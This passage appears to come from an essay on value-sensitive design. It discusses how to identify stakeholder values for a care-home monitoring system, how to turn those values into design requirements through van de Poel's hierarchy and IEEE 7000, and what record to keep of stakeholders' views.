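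The capability approach, which Jacobs and Huldtgren list among their mid-level theories, was partly a response to this problem. It judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* presents it as a remedy for designers' failure to ask whether stakeholders should value what they value. A team using it would ask whether the resident is satisfied and also whether she can get to the toilet in time.

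The researcher can also test the resident's answer by telling her about a home where someone comes within five minutes of a call, or by asking what she would want for a friend. The best test is to have the home answer her calls faster for two weeks and then ask her again. If she changes her mind, the researcher should record both answers.

Researchers can misuse the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss any answer they dislike. They might say that a patient who leaves decisions to his doctor has merely adapted to being powerless, when he has thought about it and trusts her. A preference that began in bad circumstances can also be worth keeping. A man who loses his sight may come to love music and still love it if he regains his sight. A researcher who suspects an adaptive preference should therefore offer more options and ask again, and should not record a different value in its place.

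### People who cannot be asked

A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to answer even a simple question. The team then has to rely on what she said earlier, how she behaves now and what several people who know her report. It should keep these kinds of evidence separate, because they can conflict. A woman who once said she never wanted a camera in her room may now seem calm with one running, perhaps because she no longer minds it or perhaps because she does not know what it is.

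Someone who judges by consequences might give most weight to her present comfort, while someone who stresses her right to decide might follow the earlier statement. The researcher should report both, and also note what each relative stands to gain, since a daughter who sleeps better with the camera on may sincerely believe that her mother likes it.

Future generations have no values yet for a team to identify. The team can only assume that they will need certain things, such as a livable climate, and should label these needs as assumptions. Any weight given to future generations in the decision has to come from the ethical framework, because the team cannot interview them.

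### Does identification come first?

Critics can object that identifying values already involves moral choices. One is whom to ask. *Designing for Values*, a textbook chapter, limits stakeholders to the public, whereas other teams would also interview the company and its investors. Another choice is what counts as a value. Cociancig and Heuer found functional values such as efficiency alongside moral ones such as accountability, and say it is still unclear how designers should treat the difference. In *Reflexivity and value-sensitive design*, Timmersman and Mittelstadt (2014) argue that value-sensitive design doesn't make its practitioners reflect on their own position.

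This objection is correct, but it doesn't show that identification and justification are the same thing. Deciding that carers deserve an interview is a moral choice, but one can make it without agreeing with what they say. The practical question is how strictly to separate the stages.

In a strict sequence, the team finishes its research before anyone judges the results. This makes it harder to leave out inconvenient values and lets outsiders compare what people said with what the team decided. But the researchers may miss questions that would have occurred to them only during the ethical discussion. They could also do harm by running a study they should never have started, such as secretly watching residents to find out whether they object to surveillance.

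Value-sensitive design calls for teams to move back and forth between stages, but few seem to do it. Only one of the 37 AI studies reported repeating a stage, and an earlier review by Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann found repeated stages in 4 of 17 projects with other technologies. A team that can always go back may keep asking until it gets the answer it wanted. Dating every answer and keeping the old ones would make this easier to detect.

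The team can first agree on a moral minimum, a few rules that no finding can overturn, such as getting consent for the research and not discriminating against carers. This protects people who can't take part, but the rules need a justification too. Citing a treaty isn't enough, because a treaty shows what governments agreed on, which is still a fact about what people value. A long set of rules would also amount to a value list.

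Cociancig and Heuer outline two imaginary projects. In both, the researchers first write down their own values. The team designing an automated vehicle then adopts the theory of meaningful human control, which requires that the vehicle respond to human moral reasons and that people can trace what it does to a responsible person. The team designing a psychotherapy chatbot identifies and interviews stakeholders without first choosing a theory. The vehicle team would know to ask who is responsible for a crash, but it might overlook a cyclist splashed by the vehicle. The chatbot team might hear about more kinds of concerns, but it would later have to find reasons for ranking them.

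For most teams, it seems best to set a short minimum, identify values before ranking them, and go back to stakeholders whenever the ethical discussion raises a question the team can't answer from the interviews.

### From a value to a design requirement

Once someone has decided that a value should guide the design, engineers need to know what to build. In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a general rule about what the technology should or shouldn't do, and a design requirement describes a particular feature. Designers work down the hierarchy, making each level more specific than the one above. They then check the result by working back up, asking which norm and value each requirement serves.

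Suppose the resident who wants the system off during washing has confirmed that she is worried about her dignity, and the decision-makers agree to protect it. The table shows two ways to derive more specific requirements from that value.

| Level | A version that keeps her meaning | A version that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Dignity, in the sense that her daughter needn't think of her as someone who can't wash herself | Dignity |
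| Norm | Relatives can't learn from the system when a carer is washing a resident | The system doesn't show residents' bodies |
| Design requirement | Relatives can open the virtual room only at night, while staff get fall alerts at all times | During washing, the relatives' screen displays "personal care in progress" |

In the version on the right, the message on the screen tells the resident's daughter exactly what the resident wanted to keep from her. This version still looks reasonable at every level, because an engineer who sees only the word "dignity" will naturally think of nakedness, and the message hides the resident's body completely.

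Even the version on the left can fail. If the resident needs washing at three in the morning, her daughter may see a carer beside the bed. The system could show an empty, quiet room instead, but that would deceive the daughter. The engineers should send this question about honesty back to the people making the ethical decision.

*Refining Value Sensitive Design* notes Van de Poel's point that working down the hierarchy "is hardly deductive", because a designer can usually specify a value in more than one way. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance written for a European project on digital farming, starts with autonomy. One of its norms is not to manipulate users' decisions, and its requirements include showing users their options with the pros and cons. This may suit a farmer choosing between two fertilizers, but it would help Mr. Smith less, since he keeps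 returning to his doctor because something else is worrying him.

Engineers already do something similar with safety. The textbook chapter gives the example of a norm that a bridge must hold five times its expected load, which engineers can meet with different structures. They can calculate whether a bridge meets this norm, but to find out whether a screen protects a resident's dignity, they have to describe the screen to her and ask.

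Reijers and Gordijn object that the hierarchy gives no reason to follow its norms. In one example, the value of democracy leads to the norm of one vote per person, which leads to the requirement of one voting pass per voter, but nothing in the hierarchy shows that democracy is good. Umbrello replies that van de Poel repeatedly tells designers to consider reasons. Both points are fair. A designer could just as easily work down from the prejudiced resident's wish to a screen with carers' photographs, so someone has to judge the value before it goes at the top of the hierarchy.

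### The IEEE 7000 standard

Engineers who want an official procedure can use IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE approved in June 2021 and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC then adopted. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an organization explores the concept of a system, then elicits and prioritizes ethical values with selected stakeholders. It turns these values into ethical requirements and designs the system to reduce the risks to them. It must be able to trace each value through to the design.

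The standard puts finding values before writing requirements, as van de Poel's hierarchy assumes. But it combines eliciting and prioritizing values in one process, whereas Boenink and Kudina separate identifying values from deliberating about them. Combining them is efficient, but a value given low priority early on could be dropped before anyone has interpreted it properly. A team following the standard can avoid this by making a full record of what people said before it ranks any values.

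The British Standards Institution lists the standard's international edition, *Systems and software engineering. Life cycle management* (2022), as current, and IEEE reviews each of its standards at least every ten years. Using the standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't guarantee that a product is legal. According to the scope note for ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), the standard also contains no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness. A court couldn't use it to decide whether to prefer equally reliable flags or an equal risk of a wrong flag.

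Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, say that case studies have tested the method behind the standard. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, with Spiekermann as vice-chair, so evaluations by outsiders would be more convincing. IEEE doesn't independently test the soundness of the judgements in its standards.

### The record to pass on

The people making the ethical decision have usually not met the stakeholders, so they need a record that is short enough to read but detailed enough to show what each value word means. One page per value is a reasonable length, with the interview passages attached. The example below is for the resident and the washing.

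| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and who didn't | 14 residents, 9 relatives and 6 carers. Nobody with advanced dementia could answer |
| The person's own words, with the date and the question | "Nobody needs to see that." March 4, when asked about using the system at night |
| The kind of evidence | She raised it herself. She didn't pick it from a list, and nobody spoke for her |
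| The preferred reading | She doesn't want her daughter to know that she needs help washing |
| Rival readings, and how the researcher tested them | She doesn't want anyone to see her body. She rejected this when asked about a view that hid her body but showed a carer |
| Unresolved differences | Two relatives want to see when carers come and go, because they worry about neglect |
| Predictions, kept apart from values | Relatives expect that carers will be slower if nobody can check on them |
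| The researchers' own values | The lead researcher dislikes monitoring. The client wants fewer lawsuits |
| What would reopen the inquiry | The supplier adds live video, a new group of residents arrives, or a resident complains |

The row on the researchers' values is based on *About VSD*, which distinguishes between designers' values, stakeholders' values and the values that a technology explicitly supports. A reader who knows that the lead researcher dislikes monitoring can check whether she looked hard enough for residents who welcome it.

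The record should leave the ranking of values blank. After the decision, the people who made it can add which values they put first, what they compromised on and why. Herrmann and colleagues recommend documenting these choices and how they relate to stakeholders' views. For instance, if the home lets the two worried relatives see when carers come and go, the record should state that this compromised the residents' dignity, so that nobody later assumes the residents had agreed.

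Organizations that follow IEEE 7000 can keep this information in a value register. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), the register shows why an organization made or rejected a decision. If a value isn't realized as planned, or an unexpected one appears, the organization can start a new analysis. A team should also set a date to check whether people's values have changed, perhaps six months after launch, because few people will think to report a change.

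The record itself can cause harm. In a home with 14 participants, a daughter may recognize her mother from one sentence about washing, even if the record doesn't name her. Before passing on a resident's words, the researcher should show them to the resident, tell her who will receive them, and offer to paraphrase them. If the resident still objects, the researcher can report only that some residents don't want relatives to know when they receive personal care.
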